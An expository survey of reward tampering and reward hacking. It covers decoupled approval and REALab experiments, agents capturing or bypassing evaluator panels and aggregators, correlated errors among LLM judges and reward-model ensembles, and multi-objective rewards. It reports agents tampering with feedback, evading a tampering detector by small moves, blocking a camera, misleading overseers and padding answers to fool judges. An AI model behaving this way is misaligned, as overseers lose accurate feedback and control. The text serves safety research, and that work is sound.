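Even a reliable source helps only if the agent uses it properly. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a game with two options, one of which was worth a point. After four rounds, the reports about the options reversed. Either the options had swapped values or the reporter had started lying about every round, and the record would look the same in either case, like the paired worlds in the No Free Lunch proof. Khah then added one verified result, which was enough to tell the two cases apart.

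Qwen2.5-72B identified a lying reporter every time. But it also called an honest reporter a liar in 38 per cent of cases where nothing had changed, and the rate depended on irrelevant details such as which round the verified result came from. Even in games where the two Qwen models had correctly said that the reporter was lying, they accepted the reporter's word more than 80 per cent of the time when asked separately which of two new options paid. The models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so newer models that can reason before answering may do much better.

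### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupled feedback into a training method. The method replaces reward with approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise its next rating. The agent therefore has no reason to prepare for tampering later, but it would still gain from an action that tampers immediately.

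Decoupling deals with immediate tampering. At each step:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy.
2. It carries out the first action and asks the supervisor to rate the second.
3. Training uses the rating to make the second action more or less likely.

If the first action tampers with the rating, the benefit goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about.

Take an agent that works or tampers with equal probability. The supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. With the policy-gradient rule from the litter robot example and a learning rate of 1, four combinations are equally likely:

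| Action carried out | Action rated | Rating received | Change in the score for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | +5 |

The average change is −0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on ratings. In ordinary training the agent always receives a rating for the action it carried out, so only the first and last rows occur. The average change is then +2.25, and tampering becomes more likely.

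The general proof writes the received rating as δ(k) + c, where δ(k) is the supervisor's real rating of the action k and c is the amount added by tampering. The average policy-gradient update is

E[(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) × ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

where π(k) is the probability of choosing k and ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. The right-hand side separates c from k, which is valid because the agent drew the two actions independently. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1 and pushes towards one action cancel pushes towards the others. Only the real rating remains. The cancellation holds on average, so large amounts of tampering still make individual updates erratic.

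### A test with movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in the simulated 3D world of *REALab* (2020), which stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own feedback. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to a large apple worth 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
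|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with reward the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Q-learning estimates a value for each action. The last agent in the table had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate, but approval without decoupling had already removed most of the tampering. Agents trained without decoupling didn't seek out the blocks, but they did exploit any they came across on the way to the apples.

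The penalty failed even though the detector had worked well on an agent it hadn't seen. The agent in training learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupled approval avoids this problem because the supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering.

The approval in these tests came from a neural network trained on the true reward, so the ratings were unusually accurate. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that the agent never carries out, which is harder than judging results. Each result is also an average of only two training runs, and *REALab* acknowledges that its blocks offer fewer ways to tamper than the real world does.

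The proof also requires tampering to affect all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises its own ratings. An example would be flattery that persuades a supervisor to approve of flattery. Decoupling is not guaranteed to prevent this, but they suspect it would still help while such actions are rare.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) later kept the short-sighted agent but had the overseer rate the action the agent actually takes. The overseer must judge how useful the action is likely to be without seeing how it turns out. In one grid environment, an ordinary agent learned to obstruct a camera so that it could score twice with the blocks it was moving, but the MONA agent didn't. When the ratings depended on real outcomes, cheating over several steps could return. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer, including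 a human one, about its current action.

### From faulty evaluators to captured ones

The majority theorem assumes that at most q sources are corrupt and that the agent's actions cannot change how many are. But an agent that attacks its evaluators can raise that number. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can influence the corruption, or when it receives false information about which state it is in and might, for example, mistake a corrupt room for the safe laboratory.

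Suppose five evaluators vote on whether the agent's work is acceptable, and the agent has a 10 per cent chance of capturing each one. It needs three votes. If the captures are independent, the chance of getting at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single evaluator. Now add a 5 per cent chance that all the evaluators share a weakness that lets the agent capture them together. They might run on the same server, or read the same log file, which the agent can edit.

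| Evaluators | Chance of capturing a majority, independent weaknesses only | With a 5% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

Adding evaluators nearly eliminates the first risk, but the second never falls below 5 per cent. With five evaluators, the designers would gain more by halving the chance of a shared weakness than by adding six more evaluators of the same kind. Judgement errors can have a similar minimum rate even when nobody attacks the panel. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, for about 5 per cent of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, every model gave a wrong answer, so no vote among them could have produced the right one.

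The figures also assume a single attempt. An agent that could make ten independent attempts without anyone noticing would have about an 8 per cent chance of capturing three of the five evaluators, even without a shared weakness. Dissent can therefore be more useful as a reason to investigate than as a vote. If a single dissenting evaluator is enough to trigger an investigation, an agent that relies on independent weaknesses has to capture all five to avoid one, and its chance of doing so is 1 in 100,000. However, this rule also lets one mistaken or obstructive evaluator delay good work.

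### Seizing the number after the vote

The most serious objection to using several evaluators is that training usually needs a single reward. An aggregator, such as a majority rule, turns the evaluators' votes into one number, and the agent can take control of that number without influencing any evaluator. Everitt and colleagues observe in their 2021 paper on reward tampering that an agent may have an incentive to tamper with the output of its reward program as well as with the program itself.

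If the agent has a separate 10 per cent chance of seizing the final number, its overall chance of controlling its reward is 19 per cent with one evaluator, 10.8 per cent with five, and still just over 10 per cent with eleven. The evaluators are worth having, but beyond a certain point adding more makes little difference because they do not stop the agent from seizing the final number.

Aggregation also discards information that could expose the attack. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) points out that an evaluator that outputs a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is internally. Under a majority rule, a vote of three to two produces the same reward as a unanimous one. If the designers keep the individual votes somewhere the agent can't write, they can recompute the result. If only two of the five evaluators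 approved but the agent received a reward of 1, something went wrong after the vote, and the designers can discard that reward before it affects training.

Decoupled approval also offers some protection if the agent in the two-action example tampers by replacing every rating with 10 instead of adding 10 to it. Its score for tampering then falls by 5 if it asked about working and rises by 5 if it asked about tampering, so the replaced ratings have no effect on average. The unaltered ratings still make tampering less likely, but at half the previous speed. If one act of tampering fixes the number permanently, no unaltered ratings remain and learning stops. The method also affects only what training reinforces, so an agent that already wants a high number and can plan how to get one would still have a reason to tamper.

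### What to protect, and who chooses the evaluators

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats better evaluation and restricted access as complementary, since a more accurate judge doesn't keep an agent away from the score. With several evaluators, the designers have to protect:

- the evaluators and the evidence they use
- the votes on their way to the aggregator
- the aggregator's program, including any weights it gives to evaluators
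- the final number, until the learning algorithm has read it
- the list of evaluators and the procedure for changing it

Africa and Ting similarly conclude that designers will probably have to verify that a model can't influence the channels they use to evaluate it.

Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a very capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper, such as current-RF optimisation. Independent evaluators could still be useful alongside such a design, because an agent with no incentive to change its reward function may have been given the wrong one.

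An agent that can choose its evaluators doesn't have to corrupt any of them, a risk that is easy to overlook. Suppose 4 of 20 available evaluators approve almost anything. A random panel of five has about a 3 per cent chance of including at least three of them, but anyone who chooses the panel and knows which four they are can guarantee it. Developers could also create a lenient panel unintentionally if they keep replacing the evaluator that disagrees most often because it looks unreliable. Random selection limits the influence of a biased chooser, but somebody still has to decide which evaluators are eligible.

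The agent can't make these choices from its own experience. Everitt and colleagues point out that even with decoupled feedback, a world where every source is sound can look exactly like one where every source is corrupt in the same way. People therefore have to decide which sources to treat as safe and how many of the others might fail. Ghasemi and Crowley's trusted checks depend on the same kind of decision, because the designers write them by hand. If the designers choose badly, the agent will learn to trust the evaluators that share their mistake.

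## How shared errors limit a panel of evaluators

An agent can exploit its evaluators without taking control of them if they all make the same mistake. Suppose four language models judge an agent's summaries and all four overrate long ones. The agent can then raise its reward by padding its summaries, without tampering with the judges, their votes or the final number. This is reward hacking but not wireheading, and protecting the reward channel doesn't prevent it.

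A panel helps less when its judges share more of their errors. Most research on this question uses either language models that judge answers or reward models, which are neural networks trained on human preferences to score text. Researchers usually call a group of judges a panel and a group of reward models an ensemble, but the same mathematics applies to both.

### The effective number of judges

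A judge's error is the score it gives minus the score the answer deserves. Suppose each of J judges has errors with mean zero and variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. If the aggregator averages the scores, the panel's error is the mean of the judges' errors, ē.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², and taking the mean divides the total by J²:

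Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²]/J² = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors of four judges have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is σ² × (0.25 + 0.375), or 62.5 per cent of one judge's error variance. With independent errors, it would be 25 per cent.

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges that would have the same error variance as the panel:

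J_eff = J/[1 + (J − 1)ρ]

For the four judges it is 4/2.5 = 1.6. As the panel grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling | none | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Four judges with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth more than a hundred with a correlation of 0.5.

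The formula leaves out any constant error. If every judge overrates every answer by 0.1, the best answer still scores highest, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out. The agent can exploit only errors that differ from one answer to another.

### Why agreement can be misleading

Common-mode error is the part of the error that all the judges share. If c is this part and u is a judge's own independent error, each judge's total error is c + u. Afrin and Shihab compare the panel's error with its disagreement D, the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean:

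Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

E[D] = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error c is missing from the second formula because it moves every score, and therefore the mean, by the same amount. Disagreement measures only the errors that averaging reduces. Take two panels of four judges, where each judge has a total error variance of 1:

| | Shared variance | Each judge's own variance | Variance of the panel's error | Average disagreement |
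|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Panel B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

Panel B disagrees more than four times as much and is much more accurate.

Developers can't measure the shared error from the scores, however many they collect. Suppose all four judges give a long summary 0.8 and a short one 0.6. The long summary may be better by 0.2, or the two may be equally good and every judge may overrate the long one by 0.2. Both cases produce the same scores, so no calculation from the scores can tell them apart. In general, if each answer's true quality rises and every judge's error falls by the same amount, no score changes. The mirror worlds in the No Free Lunch proof are indistinguishable for the same reason.

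Developers therefore need an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. Because noise in a single anchor can look like error the judges share, developers need two anchors with independent errors. They calculate the judges' errors against each anchor separately and take the covariance between the two sets of results. Each anchor's noise appears in only one set, so on average it adds nothing to the covariance.

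A panel works best when its evaluators are of different kinds, such as an exact check and a separate judge. Two models from different families would be a doubtful choice. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such models, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the models tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

### How search finds the errors

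An agent that tries many answers and keeps the one with the highest score is likely to keep one that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab set a limit on this effect for an agent that searches K candidates. They assume that large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from any constant offset, the expected overstatement of the winning answer is then at most

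√(2v ln K)

The proof has four steps, where z is the panel's error on one candidate and λ is any positive number:

1. By the assumption about large errors, the expected value of e^(λz) is at most e^(λ²v/2).
2. For the largest of the K errors, e^(λz) is at most the sum of that quantity over all K candidates, so its expected value is at most K × e^(λ²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln K)/λ + λv/2.
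4. This is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K/v), which gives the formula.

The winner's error can't be larger than the largest error, so the limit applies to it too. For the four judges with a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.625σ². The table gives the limit in standard deviations of one judge's error.

| Candidates searched | One judge | Four judges, correlation 0.5 | Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | Four independent judges |
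|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,048,576 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. Doubling it requires K⁴ candidates, which means going from 32 to about a million. Even so, searching more candidates can easily cancel the benefit of adding judges. An unlimited panel choosing among 1,024 candidates has the same limit as a single judge choosing among 32.

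Lost quality, which differs from overstatement, is the gap in quality between the best candidate and the chosen one. This gap is at most twice the limit in the table, and usually far smaller. In simulations with normally distributed errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its limit, and the average quality gap never exceeded 12 per cent.

The proof also covers an agent that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, but only if large errors remain as unlikely as before, given everything the agent has seen. This condition may fail once an agent learns that the judges give long summaries higher scores and writes more of them. The formula is therefore a better guide to choosing among existing answers than to training.

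### An audit of five judges

Afrin and Shihab tested panels on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. A very small language model wrote 32 candidate solutions to each of 320 problems, and five reward models scored them. The researchers compared all 31 possible panels of these reward models on 120 problems kept for the final test.

The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 on the judges' common scale, with an interval of 0.080 to 0.139. The panel was clearly better at avoiding inflated scores, but only slightly better at choosing correct answers.

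They also tried six ways of using the five judges:

| Rule | Correct choices | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that did best on earlier problems | 7.5% | 3.3–12.5% |
| CARE, which models the judges' shared biases | 9.2% | 4.2–14.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Minimum | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |
| Weights based on the judges' error covariances | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |

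No rule reliably beat the plain mean. Three rules scored higher, but only by one problem in 120. About 37 per cent of the test problems had at least one correct candidate, and all six rules chose a wrong candidate on most of those. The model used solved only about 3 per cent of problems per attempt, so the audit can't show how the rules would compare if a capable agent wrote the candidates.

In an earlier audit by the same researchers, four judges from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The audit's only anchor was another learned model, so the true figure may be higher.

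### Early experiments with reward-model ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging results from using several reward models to reduce overoptimisation, in which a model's reward keeps rising after the quality of its answers has begun to fall. To measure quality cheaply, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained five smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, using the same data but different random seeds, and in some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels.

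They then had the ensemble pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With the reversed labels, choosing by the mean of the five scores led to overoptimisation, but choosing by either of two more cautious rules, the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, did not. When the researchers used the scores to train a model, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

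This design used the gold model to measure quality, so it could not detect errors that the small reward models shared with the gold model. Exploiting such an error would have counted as an improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times to make 25 reward models per task. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about answers optimised against one of them, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

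Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs also worked best. When the largest reward models picked from several candidate summaries, a separate evaluator preferred the chosen summary to the original model's in these shares of cases:

- 85.3 per cent with a single reward model
- 87.3 per cent with five that shared a pretraining run
- 90 per cent with five from different pretraining runs

But some hacks worked on every reward model in the panel. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a model towards answers unlike any in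 the reward models' training data, where the reward models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, later proved results that fit both papers. Training on an increasingly large ensemble of reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero, but reward hacking persists at any ensemble size if the models share an error.

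### A generator that fooled four model families

Rewording a question or changing a random seed produces fairly similar judges, so a panel from different developers might seem safer. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested such a panel in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. The reward for each solution was the logarithm of the probability that a judge gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?"

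Training the model on its own judgements of its solutions at first worked almost as well as training it on the correct answers, and accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty phrases, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and repeated the final answer many times.

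The researchers then added frozen versions of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo to the panel and averaged the four rewards. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the model found solution templates that most of the judges approved.

This result is more striking because the reward averages the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, which means one confident objection lowers it sharply. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99 per cent and the fourth gives it 0.1 per cent, the average is (3 × ln 0.99 + ln 0.001)/4 ≈ −1.73, about the same reward as if all four had given it 18 per cent. One confident dissenter could therefore have stopped the templates from raising the reward, and the rising reward suggests that none of the judges objected strongly enough.

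### Nine judges and two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much nine language-model judges from seven model families share their errors. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

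The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula, the nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. Judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have reached about 94 per cent. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though developers would need correct answers to identify that judge.

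Unanimity was also weak evidence that the judges were right. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. Across four sets of tasks, the weighting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights.

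People often disagree on these difficult items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the effective number was also 1.99 when the judges chose the better of two responses, a task the panel got right 92.7 per cent of the time.

### When every judge is wrong

The effective number summarises how pairs of judges behave, but it doesn't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three judges each approve half of all bad answers, and there are four equally common kinds of bad answer:

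| Kind of bad answer | First panel: judges fooled | Second panel: judges fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | B and C |

In both panels, any two judges are fooled together by a quarter of bad answers, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But a quarter of bad answers fool every judge in the first panel, while none fool every judge in the second, so an agent searching for a bad answer that every judge approves can succeed only against the first panel.

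No vote can correct a mistake that every member of a panel makes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* proves this limitation in general and measures it across 67 models from 21 providers. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but the limitation applies to both tasks.

Every model failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5 per cent. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about seven. The observed rate is uncertain because there were so few of these failures (95 per cent interval 3.0 to 8.1 per cent). The models also failed together on 7.9 per cent of a set of programming tasks. Even a small set of shared failures can matter a great deal in training, because the agent can learn to produce answers of that kind.

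### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

The choice of aggregator determines what happens when judges disagree. In this example, five judges score three answers, and the last column uses Coste and colleagues' penalty, half the variance of the scores:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.7 from all five | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
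| Bad, but fools four judges | 0.9 from four, 0.1 from one | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Bad, and fools all five | 0.9 from all five | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An agent choosing between the first two answers would pick the bad one under the mean and the sound one under either of the other rules. However, the minimum would also lead it to reject an excellent answer that one judge had misread, because the scores would look the same as those in the second row. If all three answers are available, the agent would pick the one that fools every judge, whichever rule it uses.

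In Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the three rules turn out to be versions of one formula:

Pessimistic reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is a judge's score, and β sets how cautious the rule is. The formula models an adversary who can give more weight to the low scores but is penalised for doing so. When β is very large, the adversary can't shift the weights, and the result is the mean. When β is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. For the second answer in the table, the result falls from 0.74 to 0.41 at β = 0.2 and to 0.10 as β approaches zero.

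If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The penalty in the table corresponds to β = 1. With a smaller β, which makes the penalty stronger, the approximation can fail badly. At β = 0.05 it gives the second answer a score of −0.28, although no judge scored that answer below 0.1.

Hahami and colleagues conclude that the mean of the judges' scores is good enough when a strong penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one. The minimum score is better suited to cases where a judge could be wrong by almost any amount. However, the minimum can do worse than the mean in a small or highly correlated ensemble, because it ignores every score except the lowest. Penalising disagreement among the judges requires a good estimate of the variance in their scores, but with only five judges the typical error in that estimate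 is about 71 per cent.

No single rule did best across the experiments. Cautious rules had a clear advantage in Coste and colleagues' tests with reversed labels. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the differences were small. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, though cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on one task. Afrin and Shihab found no reliable difference in the quality of the chosen answers. The choice of rule seems to matter most when judges make large errors that the other judges don't share.

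None of the rules corrects an error that all the judges share. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking items in a list, trains the members of its ensemble on different parts of the data and subtracts a penalty for disagreement, but acknowledges that a bias common to all of them remains.

### What makes evaluators differ usefully

Changing the prompt does little to reduce shared errors. The effective number of Kohli's nine judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when he reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers or made the judges' output more random. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, apparently because they reasoned their way to the same mistakes.

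Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining runs show that different training data helps more. But the runs used different samples from the same collection of web text, so the reward models could still learn the same patterns. The models were also fine-tuned on the same human preferences, so if people slightly prefer longer summaries, every model can learn to exaggerate that preference.

Using judges from different model families only modestly reduces their shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Removing Gemini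 from the full panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

A judge's model family can still affect how easy it is to fool. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on GSM8K against one judge at a time. With the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 68 to 100 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 33 to 9 per cent. With the largest Qwen2.5 judge, the share accepted rose from 47 to 58 per cent and the share correct stayed at 33 per cent.

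Wang also measured the rise in each judge's acceptance of wrong answers as a share of the largest possible rise. Among judges of similar size from three families, this share ranged from 37 to 85 per cent. A strong judge could still miss simple faults. The largest Qwen2.5 judge accepted a solution that was right until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A developer who adds a weak judge for variety may therefore gain little, especially if the panel averages its scores.

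Changing the method of evaluation seems more promising, because a confident tone does not affect a program that checks the answer. For example, a calculator would have shown that the sum was wrong. Rentschler and Roberts found that even occasional access to correct answers made a large difference when a model judged its own solutions. When they included the correct answer in 10 per cent of the judge's prompts, accuracy remained stable through long training, and at 1 per cent it declined only slightly.

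They suggest that the known answers anchored the judge's standard of correctness. The logarithmic reward may also have helped, because a rare but severe loss can outweigh frequent small gains. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 90 to 99 per cent adds only about 0.1 to the reward, whereas a wrong answer that the judge rejects with 99.9 per cent confidence earns −6.9.

An exact check covers only what it tests. In the digit task, for example, a model learned to get just the last two digits right. No program can decide whether a summary is good, but a program could count how many of an article's key figures appear in it. This check would have exposed the summaries that left out numbers. On its own, it would reward a bare list of figures, so the developers would still need a judge to assess whether the summary makes sense.

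Adding human judges may also make a panel more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human judges would count as between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison probably favours people, because the simulated human votes were drawn independently and the human majority's answer was treated as correct.

The correlation between evaluators' errors may change during training, whichever evaluators developers choose. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training made their reward models disagree more about which answers were better, but all of them still rewarded the same hacks. Developers therefore have to measure the evaluators' errors again on the trained agent's answers, using a check from outside the panel.

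## Replacing one reward with several objectives

A panel of judges estimates a single quantity, such as the quality of a summary, so if two judges disagree, at least one is wrong. Designers can instead measure several quantities. A house robot that clears a room quickly but knocks over a lamp can get a high score for tidiness and a low one for safety, and both scores can be correct. Averaging the judges' scores reduces error, but designers who average tidiness and safety are choosing how much tidiness makes up for a broken lamp.

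An agent with several objectives can receive a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of such agents.

### Four rules for choosing a plan

The agent can carry out only one plan, so it needs a rule for comparing the lists. Suppose the robot has four plans, and compares them in one of these ways:

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Here both weights are 1.
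- The minimum counts only the lowest score.
- Thresholds in order of priority put one objective first until it is good enough. Here the robot needs a safety score of at least 1, and then maximises tidiness.
- A concave function gives less for each further gain. Here the robot adds up −e^(−x) for the two scores x, so each further loss also costs more than the last.

| Plan | Tidiness | Safety | Sum | Minimum | Safety of at least 1, then tidiness | Concave |
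|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −0.100 |
| Steady | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 8 | −0.082 |
| Hasty | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 | −0.368 |
| Reckless | 40 | −3 | 37 | −3 | fails | −20.1 |

The sum rule picks the reckless plan, the minimum rule picks the slow one, the threshold rule picks the hasty one, and the concave-function rule picks the steady one.

Only the sum lets extreme tidiness make up for poor safety, and changing the weights doesn't prevent this. If tidiness counts for an eighth as much as safety, the steady plan wins with 3.5 points against 2 for the reckless one. But the reckless plan wins again if its tidiness score rises above 52. Under the other three rules, it would lose even with a tidiness score of a million. The concave function limits how much tidiness can add because −e^(−x) never rises above zero. A square root also gives less for each further gain,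 but it has no upper limit, so enough tidiness would outweigh any fixed loss of safety.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Let w be the weight of tidiness relative to safety. The hasty plan beats the steady one only if w is above 0.75, and beats the reckless one only if w is below about 0.13, so no weighting selects the hasty plan. Yet it is the best plan for an owner who wants the room as tidy as possible while keeping the safety score at 1 or more. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this limitation as one of its main arguments against combining objectives with weights.

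The other rules also have drawbacks. The minimum rule's choice loses five points of tidiness to gain half a point of safety. That choice also depends heavily on the units: if the designers divided every tidiness score by ten, the rule would pick the hasty plan instead of the slow one. The threshold rule ignores any safety above 1, and if every plan fell below that threshold, it would choose the safest one, however little cleaning that involved.

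In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list the choice of scales as an unsolved problem. They also warn that an agent with many objectives and a very cautious rule might never act, but suggest that this could be a good time to ask a person. They prefer a concave rule, and report that it found a solution faster than a threshold rule on a simple test problem called BreakableBottles. One reply to their essay proposes using both rules. The agent would use a concave function to combine its safety objectives, do the same for its performance objectives, and always give the safety group priority.

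The result also depends on when the agent takes the minimum. Suppose a robot scores 10 for tidiness and 0 for safety on half of all days, and the reverse on the rest. Both scores average 5, so the minimum of the averages is 5, but the minimum on every day is 0. Designers who don't think a safe day makes up for an injury on another day should take the minimum each day and then average. In other cases the long-run averages may matter instead. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an agent that receives only the combined number can't optimise for the averages, while one that receives the vector of separate scores can do either.

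### Is a single reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is sufficient to produce the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. The idea builds on an older claim by Richard Sutton and Michael Littman that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal (quoted in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021). Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help or set up a company.

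Vamplew and colleagues point out that this closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They argue that designers should give such an agent further objectives, such as safety and respect for the law. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but say a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them. They regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector with one entry.

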